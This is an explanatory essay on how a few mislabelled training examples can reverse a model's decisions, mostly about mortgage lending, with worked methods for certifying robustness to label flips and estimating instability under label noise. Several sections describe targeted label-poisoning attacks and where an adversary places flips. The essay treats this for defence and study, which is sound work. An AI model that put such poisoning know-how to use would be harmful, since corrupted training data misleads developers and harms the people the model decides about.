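# Deferring Decisions That Depend on a Few Training Labels

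## How a few training labels can decide a person's outcome

Suppose a lender's statistical model refuses a mortgage application. The lender built the model from records of past applications, each labeled "approved" or "denied". If three of those labels had been reversed and the lender had built the model in exactly the same way, the model would have approved the application. The applicant's income, debts and credit history are the same in both cases, so the different outcome comes from three labels on other people's records. If the lender knows that some of its labels are wrong but not which ones, it can't rule out that a mistake in someone else's record caused the refusal.

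Models of this kind are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects training examples, each of which pairs a person's features (income, debts, size of the loan) with a label, the recorded outcome. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features as closely as possible, and the developer then applies the rule to new people. The algorithm cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones. A label flip is a change of one training label to the opposite class.

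Changing a single training label can reverse a model's decision. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) trained a hate-speech classifier on online comments after deliberately mislabelling 1,000 of 9,632 examples. The classifier marked the harmless comment "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. Correcting the label of one training comment, "TRUTH NO LIE", reversed the decision. On the same data, Yang and colleagues found that relabelling a small number of examples would overturn even some highly confident predictions.

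### Where wrong labels come from

Clerical error is the most obvious source of wrong labels. US lenders report their mortgage decisions in a file called the Loan Application Register, and examiners check samples of it against the original loan files. In its guidelines for these checks, the FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, gives the example of a lender that has coded withdrawn applications as denials. A model trained on that register would learn from denials that never happened. The guidelines, which cover data from 2018 on, also set when a lender must correct its records. In a register of more than 100,000 entries, examiners sample up to 159 and order a correction if they find four errors in the same field, or about 2.5%. For the smallest registers, the threshold is 10%. A large register with one wrong decision in every hundred would usually pass, though the thresholds are not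 estimates of how many entries are wrong.

Other labels accurately record a judgement that could have gone the other way. Kahneman and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, list loan underwriters among the professionals whose judgements vary by chance, and note that researchers have repeatedly found professionals contradicting their own earlier judgements of the same data. *Weighted Noise*, a study of US bank supervision, found that examiners disagree about how much weight an issue deserves even when they agree that it exists. Those examiners rate banks, so the study applies to lending only by analogy.

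A label can also record an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Even when recorded correctly, such a label depends partly on chance. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying will default one time in five, but the data contain only one outcome because the lender cannot repeat the loan. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that other draws of the labels would have been just as plausible and would have produced other models, with different predictions for the same person.

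Estimating how much past discrimination has distorted the labels is harder. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, hypothesised that mortgage records reflect racial and gender bias among lenders, but warned that they were not experts in the field. Later evidence suggests a modest effect, at least for race in recent years. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data and found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of one or two percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from their data account for at least part of it. If minority applicants made up a fifth of a register and bias caused an entire two-point gap, it would make about 0.4% of all labels wrong. That share is small, but every error would be a minority applicant wrongly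 recorded as a denial.

Finally, someone may flip labels on purpose. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) treats such attacks as a major threat to supervised learning. Research on them is useful even for a mortgage register, where sabotage seems unlikely. An attacker puts the flips where they do the most damage, so a decision that withstands every attack with 100 flips also withstands any 100 honest mistakes.

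### The plausible label set and the flip radius

A developer who cannot say which labels are wrong may still be able to put limits on the error. Meyer and colleagues do so with three quantities. The number k is the most labels that may be wrong. The vector Δ gives, for each label, the range within which the true value may differ from the recorded one. The condition φ picks out the people whose labels may change at all. The plausible label set contains every version of the labels that respects all three limits. For recorded labels y and features x, it is the set of all y′ such that

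- y′ differs from y in at most k places,
- y′ᵢ − yᵢ lies in Δᵢ for every example i, and
- y′ᵢ differs from yᵢ only where φ(xᵢ) is true.

A spam filter's developer might check a small portion of the training emails by hand and estimate that up to 2% are mislabeled. Then k is 2% of the number of emails. With the classes coded as −1 and +1, flipping a label adds or subtracts 2, and φ excludes no emails. Salaries need a different set. If a company believes that it has underpaid women by up to $10,000 each, φ selects the women, Δ runs from zero to $10,000, and k can be as large as the whole dataset. But the company could equally say that it has overpaid men, in which case only men's salaries may change, and only downwards. Both sets describe the same pay gap, but they can give different answers about whose predictions are secure. Meyer and colleagues accept this. They hold that no single set is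 right and that developers should choose one together with domain experts.

These sets are too large for anyone to retrain the model on every label vector. With 10,000 yes-or-no labels and k set to 100, the number of possible vectors has more than 240 digits.

A simple model might decide each application by majority vote among the five most similar past applications. If three of the five were refused and two approved, the model refuses the new application, and flipping one of the three refusal labels reverses the decision. If all five were refused, reversing the decision takes three flips. The flip radius of a decision is the largest number of label flips that cannot change it, whichever labels are flipped. It is zero for the first applicant and two for the second.

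A decision is robust if no label vector in the plausible label set changes it. When φ allows every label to flip, this means the flip radius is at least k. When φ is narrower, a decision with a smaller flip radius can still be robust, because the flips that would reverse it fall on records the developer trusts. A case is unstable if its decision fails the chosen test.

### Why some cases must be unstable

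Even a good model can't be expected to avoid unstable cases entirely. If a model refuses an applicant and the labels matter to her case at all, some other set of labels would have led to an approval. If we turn the recorded labels into that set by flipping one at a time, the refusal becomes an approval at some step, and just before that step a single label decides her case. Only a model that ignores its labels is sure to avoid this, and such a model has learned nothing. Meyer and colleagues make the same observation and conclude that some people will almost surely fall into the unstable group.

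The argument proves that a tipping point exists for her, but not that the lender's actual records are near it. The theory of targeted poisoning is more informative on that question. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which a learner sees a record of past coin tosses and must predict one more. An adversary who already knows the outcome of that toss has altered up to a share η of the record. Since there is only one coin, altering an example amounts to flipping its label.

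Let p be the coin's chance of landing heads. An accurate learner must nearly always predict heads when p is ½ + √η, and nearly always tails when p is ½ − √η. Between those two values, its rate of predicting heads climbs from about 0 to about 1. This interval divides into about 1/√η pieces of width 2η, and in at least one piece the rate must climb by an amount of order √η. If a coin's bias lies in that piece, the adversary can shift its apparent bias from one end of the piece to the other. Every learner therefore has, for some coin, an error of order √η beyond the unavoidable one. When 1% of the record is altered, this extra error is 10%, up to a constant factor. For richer families of models, the bound grows to √(dη), where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases the family can label in every possible way.

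Deterministic learners, which use no randomness, do much worse. One such learner predicts whichever side of a coin came up more often. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so altering about 100 entries, 1% of the record, is nearly always enough to reverse the prediction. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that every deterministic learner has this weakness when no rule in its family fits the data perfectly. An adversary who can alter only a small fraction of the training data can push the learner's error close to 100%.

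The fair coin is the worst case. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the adversary has to alter about 4,000 of the 10,000 entries. In lending, the equivalent of a fair coin is an applicant whose closest counterparts were approved about half the time. The unstable cases are probably concentrated among these applicants, but how many there are in a given dataset has to be measured.

### The proposal to hand unstable cases over

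Meyer and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a developer perhaps should not use a model on a person if changing a small number of training labels could change its decision about that person. In a high-impact domain, a human could evaluate the case instead, or an auxiliary model, which is a second model that decides the cases on which the first gives no decision.

The idea appeared slightly earlier, in nearly the same words, in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022), a preprint by the same three researchers, though without the restriction to high-impact domains. The preprint also distinguishes abstaining from deferring, a distinction later work has kept. A model abstains when it gives no automated decision, which on its own leaves the applicant without an answer. It defers when it also passes the case to a named decision-maker, either a human reviewer or an auxiliary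 model. Coverage is the share of cases that the first model still decides itself, so a lender that receives 1,000 applications and holds back 150 has a coverage of 85%.

Both papers are right to make the proposal tentatively, because their experiments counted unstable cases but did not test a reviewer or a second model. The preprint recommends abstaining or deferring only where instability is infrequent, and suggests a different modelling technique or different data where it is widespread. Instability may be widespread in mortgage lending, since 38.7% of the test cases in the 2023 paper could flip if the right 1% of labels changed.

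Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, but they start from disagreement between models. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, so an applicant can learn little about her own case from a high accuracy figure. Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to search for these conflicts and involve human oversight where they find them.

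### Robust decisions can be wrong

A robust classifier is not necessarily reliable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that answers "no" to everybody, whatever its training data. Its decisions stay the same however many labels are flipped, but they are wrong for everyone who deserved a "yes".

The mortgage data show the same thing in a less extreme form. The model that Meyer and colleagues trained agreed with the recorded decision in only 61.9% of test cases, so it was wrong in 38.1%. Yet when they allowed 0.25% of the labels to change, only 11.9% of cases were unstable. Even if the model was wrong in every one of those, at least 26% of all test cases had a decision that was both robust and wrong. ("Wrong" here means different from what the lender recorded, and that record is itself a label that may be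 mistaken.)

Guaranteeing correctness requires stronger assumptions. Balcan and colleagues construct a learner that gives each prediction a level η. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if at most a share η of the training data is corrupt and the true rule belongs to the family of rules under consideration. The second condition may be roughly plausible for spam, but it is a strong assumption for mortgage lending, where two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes. When no rule in the family is perfect, the weaker guarantee is that the learner errs only where every low-error rule in the family also errs. The 2022 preprint describes a related danger, that people will take a proof of robustness as evidence that a prediction is trustworthy even when the developer has specified the possible errors badly or given the model a poorly defined task.

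An unstable decision may well be right. The applicant with three refusals and two approvals among her neighbours might indeed default if given a loan. The instability of the decision means that the records only weakly support refusing her, and a reviewer may or may not do better.

Robustness to label changes is also separate from robustness to changes in the person's own data. Suppose a model has learned from many thousands of consistent records to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 43% of income. A few flips will not move that cutoff, so the refusal of an applicant at 43.1% has a large flip radius. Yet a small correction to her stated income would get her approved. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the corresponding attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), as evasion, which alters the input to a finished model, and poisoning, which alters what the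 model learns from. Researchers have studied guarantees against evasion far more. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) still counts only a few works that prove anything about changes to the training data.

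## Proving how many label changes a decision withstands

A certificate is a proof that a decision withstands a stated number of label flips. An exact certificate finds the true flip radius. A conservative certificate proves only a lower bound, so a decision that withstands 40 flips might get a certificate for 12. For a linear model, a laptop can compute the exact flip radius of a decision in a fraction of a second. For most other models, a developer has to either accept that many robust decisions will go uncertified or replace the model with one that is easier to reason about.

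### Exact counting in linear models

A linear model multiplies each of an applicant's features by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose that the labels are +1 for "approved" and −1 for "denied", and that the model approves anyone whose score is above zero. Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients that bring the scores of past applicants as close as possible to their labels. If X is the table of past applicants' features, with one row for each person, and y is the list of their labels, the best coefficients are

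θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

A new applicant with features x gets the score θᵀx. Meyer and colleagues rearrange this score so that the labels stand alone at the end:

score = z·y = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Each entry of z is the weight of one past label in the new applicant's decision. The weights depend on everyone's features but not on the labels. When some labels change, the developer can therefore find the new score by adding up the same weights with different signs, without retraining the model.

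Flipping label i turns zᵢyᵢ into −zᵢyᵢ and so changes the score by −2zᵢyᵢ. Here is a toy case with five past applications:

| Past application | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight z | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Label y | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Contribution zy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Change in score after a flip | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.08 |

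The contributions add up to 0.69, so the model approves the applicant. To find her flip radius, we flip the most damaging label first. Flipping label 1 lowers the score to 0.09, so the model still approves her. Flipping label 2 as well lowers it to −0.41, and the model refuses her. No single flip can reverse the decision, but two can, so the flip radius is 1.

Because the labels' contributions add up, flipping one label doesn't change the effect of flipping any other, so no set of m flips can lower the score by more than the m most damaging flips do. Flipping the most damaging label first therefore always gives the right answer, and the certificate is exact. When the decision reverses, the procedure also lists the labels responsible, which someone could check against the original files.

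To account for limits on which labels may be wrong, the developer just skips the labels that φ excludes. If only the last three labels in the toy case are in doubt, the worst change is to flip labels 3 and 5. This lowers the score to 0.21, and the applicant keeps her approval. Her flip radius is still 1, but her decision is robust for this plausible label set.

The same ranking works when the labels are amounts of money. The damage is then the weight multiplied by the largest allowed change. A 2022 preprint by Meyer and colleagues gives an example with two labels, 3 and 4, whose weights are −1 and 2, so the prediction is 5. If one label may be off by up to 1, changing the second does the most damage, and the prediction can lie anywhere between 3 and 7.

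In practice, Meyer and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. XᵀX becomes XᵀX + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Their paper prints a minus sign before λI, apparently by mistake.) The rest of the derivation stays the same, but it treats λ as fixed. Developers often choose λ by comparing accuracy on labeled data. If label flips could change that choice, the calculated flip radius may be too high.

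Meyer and colleagues also suggest that the method could apply more widely, because many neural networks amount to an encoder, which turns raw inputs into features, followed by a linear layer. The method works on such a network only if the developer trained the encoder without the doubtful labels. Otherwise, flipping a label would also change the features, and the weights in z would no longer be constant.

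### Checking many applicants at once

The vector z is different for every applicant, so the exact method has to be rerun for each one. Meyer and colleagues' faster method does most of the computation in advance. Each coefficient of the model is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights from one row of (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, so the developer can use the same ranking to find the lowest and highest value each coefficient can take after k flips. For a new applicant, the developer combines these intervals into a range of possible scores. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the decision is robust.

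The weakness of this interval method is that different coefficients may reach their worst values through different flips. Suppose a model has the coefficients

θ₁ = 0.5y₁ + 0.1y₂ + 0.2y₃ and θ₂ = 0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2y₃.

All three labels are +1, and one of them may be wrong. Both coefficients equal 0.8. Flipping y₁ lowers θ₁ to −0.2, and flipping y₂ lowers θ₂ to −0.2. For an applicant whose two features both equal 1, the interval method adds these minimums and gets a lowest score of −0.4, so it can't prove that her approval is robust. But one flip can't produce both minimums. The worst single flip lowers her score from 1.6 to 0.4, so her approval is robust.

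This loss can be severe. Meyer and colleagues compared the two methods on models with a somewhat stronger penalty, chosen to keep accuracy within 2% of the best. When 1% of labels could be wrong, the interval method still proved robustness for over 60% of cases in Income, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. But they report a comparison with 2% of labels possibly wrong in which 80% of cases were robust and the interval method proved none of them.

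In return, the interval method saves time when there are many cases. These are the run times in seconds on a 2020 laptop, for Income and for the mortgage register:

| Cases checked | Income, exact | Income, interval | Mortgages, exact | Mortgages, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 37.2 | 6.8 | 73.5 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 383.5 | 30.7 | 730.2 | 10.6 |

A lender that decides applications one at a time has little reason to accept the interval method's loss of precision, since the exact method takes less than a tenth of a second per mortgage. The exact method is slower than the interval method but much faster than a general-purpose solver for integer programs, which took 498.8 seconds for 100 Income cases. Meyer and colleagues recommend the interval method for measuring robustness across a whole population. That seems doubtful when more than about 1% of labels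 may be wrong, because the measured rate could be zero even when the true rate is high. The interval method works better as a first screen. Any case it certifies is settled, and the developer can run the exact method on the rest.

### When a proof fails

When a conservative certificate fails, the case may still be stable. A developer who treats every failure as instability will defer people whose decisions no allowed label change could reverse. In the comparison at 2% above, a lender relying on the interval method alone would have deferred everyone, four-fifths of them needlessly.

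In *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Li, Wang and Wang (2023) measured this gap for the nearest-neighbour rule, which decides by a majority vote among the K most similar past cases. If K is fixed, counting votes gives the exact number of label changes a decision withstands. But developers usually choose K by testing which value best predicts held-back labels. Label flips on records quite unlike the applicant's can then change K, and therefore which neighbours vote.

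Li and colleagues' method first finds which values of K could win that test by calculating the lowest and highest error rates that the allowed flips could produce for each candidate. If four candidates have ranges of 10–20%, 10–30%, 30–40% and 30–50%, only the first two could have the lowest error, because the first candidate's error cannot exceed 20% and the last two candidates' errors cannot fall below 30%. The method then certifies a decision if, for each remaining K, the winning label leads by more than twice the number of allowed flips. This is conservative partly because the calculation counts the same flips twice, once for changing K and again for changing the neighbours' labels.

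Li and colleagues also tried every possible label flip on two small datasets to find which test decisions were actually robust to one wrong label. In a dataset of 52 salaries, 50.0% of decisions were robust, but the method certified only 33.3%. In a dataset of 649 students, 70.8% were robust and the method certified 60.0%. If someone had deferred every uncertified decision, about a quarter of those deferred in each dataset would have been robust. It is hard to know whether the gap is similar in larger datasets, where checking every flip is impossible, but it must sometimes be small. With ten flips allowed in a dataset of 10,500 criminal records, the method certified 95% of decisions, so at most 5% were robust but uncertified.

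In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) applied similar reasoning to models that sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. In their example, an employer's tree separates candidates who scored above 3 on a test from the rest. The employer hired four of the five past candidates who scored above 3, so the tree recommends hiring anyone in that group. If one label may be wrong, the correct number hired is between three and five, which is still a majority. Changing labels can also change which question best separates the candidates, so the method has to check every question that could be the best.

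Keeping track of these possibilities takes a lot of memory. On 32,561 census records, with trees two questions deep, the method certified 95.8% of decisions when 0.05% of the labels (16 of them) could be wrong. At 0.4% (130 labels), it certified 34.8%, and with more labels than that it ran out of memory on a machine with 96 gigabytes. Some of the drop in certified decisions must come from real instability and some from the looseness of the proof, but the certification rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

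Searching for actual reversals can put an upper limit on the flip radius. If three flips reverse a decision, its radius is at most two, however weak the available certificate is. The relabelling searches by Yang, Xu and Yu, described earlier, provide such limits. Meyer and colleagues tried random flips on their decision trees and found reversals for some of the uncertified cases, but many cases remained neither certified nor disproved. It would be useful for developers to record these undecided cases separately, because more computing or a better proof might clear them, while no proof can clear a case with a known reversal.

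### Adding random noise to the labels

Another approach is to build a model whose decisions are easier to certify. In 2020, Rosenfeld, Winston, Ravikumar and Kolter proposed doing this with randomized smoothing. In principle, the method flips each training label with some probability q, trains a linear classifier on the result, and repeats this for every possible pattern of flips. The smoothed model gives the applicant the decision that comes up most often. A few deliberate flips make little difference to it because the labels are already being flipped at random.

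Mohgaonkar and colleagues restate the guarantee. Let p be an upper bound on the probability that a classifier trained on noisy labels gives the opposite decision. The smoothed decision then withstands r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1−p)) / [2(1−2q) ln(q/(1−q))].

If p is 1% and q is 40%, the right-hand side is 19.9, so the certificate covers 19 flips. If p is 1% and q is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the certificate covers none. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it also makes the classifiers less accurate and less likely to agree, which raises p. For linear models, the developer doesn't have to train all these classifiers, because a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, gives a value for p directly.

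The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which the lender would have to use instead of its original one, and the method covers only linear classifiers. Since Meyer and colleagues can certify an unmodified least-squares model exactly, smoothing now matters mainly as an early step towards certificates for other models.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2021) found a way to certify decisions without any restriction on the type of model. The developer divides the training examples into separate partitions, without looking at the labels, and trains one model on each partition. The models then vote on each new case. Each label belongs to only one partition, so a flip can change at most one vote. (This requires that training on the same partition always gives the same model. Otherwise a vote could change without any flip.)

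Suppose that n₁ models vote for the winning decision and n₂ for the other one. The number of certified flips is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the winning decision and 1 if it goes to the other, and the brackets mean rounding down. The division by two reflects the fact that a model that changes sides takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the loser. With more than two classes, the developer applies the formula to each rival class and takes the smallest result.

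With a vote of 7–3 and ties going to the leader, the formula certifies that the decision withstands two label flips. If two models change their votes, the count becomes 5–5 and the decision stays the same. A third change would make it 4–6 and reverse the decision.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more flips than half the number of models, so strong guarantees require many models. Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 labeled training images in ten classes. Each model learned from only about 50 labeled images, which was feasible because the researchers first extracted useful features from all the images without using labels. For half of the test images, the decision was correct and provably withstood 392 flips.

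Such thin partitions fail when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* shows this for graph networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, such as citations between papers. In one dataset with seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 partitions left an average of four in each. With only 80 partitions, accuracy had already fallen to close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single network trained on all the labels.

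The paper's remedy is to generate extra labels inside each partition. Known labels spread along the links to neighbouring items, and then a network trained on the enlarged set adds its most confident predictions as labels. No partition uses another partition's labels, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. The extra labels typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. But the method relies on linked items usually belonging to the same class, and mortgage applications have no obvious equivalent of citations to link them.

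### Looking inside the voters

Levine and Feizi's formula treats every model in the vote as if a single flip could change its decision, which is often far too pessimistic. In the 7–3 vote, for example, each of the seven leading models might change its decision only after three flips in its own partition. Reversing the result still requires three models to change sides, which would then take nine flips, so the decision withstands eight. The basic formula certifies only two. The improvement comes entirely from a better proof, since the models and their votes are the same. If up to five labels might be wrong, a cautious lender relying on the basic formula would defer this case unnecessarily.

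EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced in 2026, generalizes this calculation. When there are two classes and the models differ in how many flips they withstand, the developer adds up the fewest flips needed to change enough votes to reverse the decision. If three of the seven models that voted for the winning class must switch, and the three least robust would do so after one, one and two flips, four flips can reverse the decision, so it withstands only three.

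The problem is harder with more than two classes because there are more ways to close the gap between the leader and the challenger. Moving a vote from the leader to the challenger closes it by two, while moving one from the leader to a third class, or from a third class to the challenger, closes it by one. Finding the combination that needs the fewest label changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to get the most value within a limit. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that the time needed to solve this version grows only with the square of the number of models.

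### Very wide neural networks

EnsembleCert requires the number of flips that each model in the vote withstands. That number is hard to get for neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each of which depends on the labels, so usually no simple formula like z·y connects the labels to the final decision.

The connection becomes simpler as the layers of a network get wider. An infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same decisions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares a new case with the training examples. The measure of similarity Q in this comparison is the neural tangent kernel. Roughly, it describes how much a small training step on one example would move the network's output on another. The score of a new case t is

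α₁y₁Q(t,1) + α₂y₂Q(t,2) + … + αₙyₙQ(t,n),

where each αᵢ is a number between zero and a limit C that the developer sets. If the αᵢ were fixed, this would be a weighted sum of labels, just as in a linear model. But training determines them, and they generally change when labels flip.

LabelCert, which Sabanayagam and colleagues published in 2025, uses an integer-program solver to search over the label flips and the resulting αᵢ together. It gave the first exact certificate for neural networks against changes to the training data, but the search is so slow that it is practical only with a few hundred labeled examples.

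ScaLabelCert, also by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, avoids the search by making C small. Training a support vector machine means choosing the αᵢ that minimize

−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼQ(i,j).

When αᵢ increases slightly, this expression changes at the rate Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼQ(i,j) − 1. No αⱼ exceeds C, so the sum is at most C·Σⱼ|Q(i,j)|. If C is small enough to keep this bound at or below 1 for every training example, the rate is never positive, whatever the labels are, and the expression reaches its minimum when every αᵢ equals C. Flipping labels then doesn't change any αᵢ, and the score becomes C times the sum of yᵢQ(t,i). The developer can rank the labels by how much damage flipping each one does and flip the worst first, as in the toy case.

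The small C restricts the model, because each training label counts with a weight equal to its example's similarity to the new case, and training no longer gives difficult examples more influence. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. In a mortgage register where approvals greatly outnumber denials, such a model might approve almost everyone, and its decisions would look very robust for that reason alone.

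Another limitation is that the certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network but only approximate for real networks, which have finite width. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from that of the support vector machine by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This difference might matter for a decision close to the boundary.

A method by Sosnin and colleagues (2025) does apply to ordinary networks. At each training step, it calculates a range for each parameter that must contain the parameter's value whichever labels are flipped. These ranges widen during training, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues they can become useless within a few steps, especially when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert certified considerably more decisions than this method, although the two certified slightly different models.

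### Are many voters better than one?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues used these tools to examine whether voting among many models is worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, they tested infinitely wide networks trained with a strong penalty on large parameters. Using inside knowledge of the models, they could guarantee that the median correct decision withstood at least 219 label flips with 10 partitions, about 26.5% more than the 173 guaranteed with 1,000 partitions. Inside knowledge added little in the larger vote because a single flip often could change a model trained on only 50 images.

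The result depends on the penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the individual models were fragile, inside knowledge hardly helped, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. A developer whose models are fragile may therefore still need many of them.

Using no partitions can work even better. A single infinitely wide network, certified with ScaLabelCert, had some correct and provably robust decisions on CIFAR-10 at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's method certified no decisions beyond 500 flips. On the simpler task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, about 80% of a single model's decisions were correct and certified at a number of flips where the best vote had no certified decisions. Splitting the data makes proofs easier but leaves each model with fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

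Certification is also faster with fewer partitions. EnsembleCert took about 5 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 50 partitions and up to nearly 2 minutes with 500.

### Which models and datasets are within reach

The table lists the largest or most demanding cases in the published experiments. These cases are not hard limits, since some of the methods would probably run on more data.

| Model | Certificate | Training data | Main limitation |
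|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, least squares | Exact | 40,731 census records | Does not cover logistic regression |
| Nearest neighbours | Conservative | 48,842 records, 50 flips | Misses some robust decisions |
| Decision tree, two questions deep | Conservative | 32,561 records, 130 flips | Runs out of memory |
| Infinitely wide neural network | Exact | 50,000 images | Only approximate for real networks |
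| Single ordinary neural network | Conservative | Small networks only | Bounds quickly become too loose |
| Vote among models of any type | Conservative | 50,000 images | Few labels for each model |

The nearest-neighbour method took only about two seconds per case on the largest dataset, so computing time is rarely an obstacle for tabular records of ordinary size. The choice of model limits the use of these methods more. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, are both common in credit scoring, but the single-model methods above do not apply to either. In logistic regression, for example, each label's weight depends on the other labels, so the simple ranking no longer gives an exact answer. None of the experiments involved a large language model.

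A lender with such a model could still train many copies on separate partitions and combine their votes. With 10,000 past loans and 101 partitions, a unanimous vote would certify 50 flips, or 0.5% of the labels, and each model would learn from about 99 loans. More loans would not ease this trade-off. To certify a decision against flips in 1% of the labels, the basic formula requires at least one model for every 50 loans, however many loans the lender has. Only a certificate that also uses an analysis of the individual models can exceed that limit.

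## Estimating instability under likely label errors

A certificate covers the most damaging arrangement of label errors, but honest mistakes seldom produce that arrangement. A developer who has a rough idea of how often labels are wrong can instead estimate how often errors at that rate would change the decision about a person. To do this, the developer alters the training labels at random, retrains the model, records the decision, and repeats the process many times.

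The five-label case from the previous section shows how much the two tests can differ. The labels contributed 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.04 to the applicant's score of 0.69, and two well-placed flips reversed her approval. Now suppose that each label is wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Of the 32 possible patterns of errors, the ones that reverse her approval are exactly those in which at least two of the first three labels are wrong. (If only one of the three is wrong, the score cannot fall below 0.01.) The probability of a reversal is

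3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A worst-case test that allows two flips would call this case unstable, yet the approval survives 97.2% of the random draws.

The 2.8% depends on the assumed error rate and on the errors being independent. If the rate is 20%, the decision reverses in 10.4% of draws. If one clerk entered the first three records and got them all right or all wrong, the decision reverses in 10% of draws at a 10% error rate.

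With more data, the gap between the two tests can become much larger. Suppose a crude model gives 10,000 past labels equal weight and approves everybody if most of them are approvals. If 5,150 labels are approvals, changing 151 of those to denials reverses the decision. But if each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 103 approvals and 97 denials flip, which nearly cancel out. The number of approvals ends up around 5,144, with a standard deviation of 14, so a reversal is practically impossible. In more realistic models, some labels count for more than others, and the errors cancel less completely.

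A developer can simulate these draws for a linear model without retraining it. Most other models need retraining for every draw, so the number of draws is usually in the tens or hundreds. That is enough to find decisions that reverse often, but not to rule out rare reversals. With a true reversal rate of 2.8%, as in the toy case, 100 draws would have about a 6% chance of showing no reversals.

### Regret

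In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for medical predictions. They first define regret for patients in the training records. A model's prediction for a patient is wrong if it differs from the true outcome, and it appears wrong if it differs from the recorded one. Regret is 1 if the prediction is wrong but appears right, or is right but appears wrong, and 0 otherwise.

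Suppose that a patient died but her record says that she survived. The developer would count a prediction of survival as correct and a prediction of death as a mistake, and would be wrong in both cases, so regret is 1 whatever the model predicts. When labels are yes-or-no and the developer takes them at face value, regret only marks which labels are wrong.

The paper's central result follows almost directly:

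expected regret = Pr(U = 1 | ỹ, x),

where U = 1 means that the label is wrong, ỹ is the recorded label and x is the patient's features. The right-hand side is the posterior noise rate, the probability that a label is wrong given what the record contains. If half of all patients die and the records miss 5% of the deaths, then 2.5% of all records are deaths entered as survivals, and 52.5% of all records say "survived". The posterior noise rate is 2.5/52.5, or 4.8%, for a record that says "survived", and zero for one that says "died".

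It also follows that better training can't remove regret. Nagaraj and colleagues tested hedging, which adjusts training to compensate for a known rate of label errors. On one intensive-care dataset, with 40% of the positive labels wrong, hedging reduced the error of a logistic regression from 33.2% to 19.4%. Regret was 19.5% with or without it. This follows from the definition of regret, since training a different model doesn't correct any labels.

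### Retraining on plausible labels

Regret does not show whether label errors would change the decision about a new person. For that, Nagaraj and colleagues retrain the model on altered labels. Their algorithm needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how often labels are wrong. The rate can be the same for everyone or vary by class, by group or by person. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Flip each training label with its posterior probability of being wrong.
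2. Discard the draw if its share of flipped labels is too far from the expected share. By default the tolerance is 10% of the expected share, so if the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, the algorithm keeps draws with between 18% and 22% of labels flipped.
3. Train a model on the altered labels.
4. Repeat until there are m models.

The second step makes the estimates steadier when m is small. It also throws away draws with unusually many errors, which are the most likely to reverse a decision.

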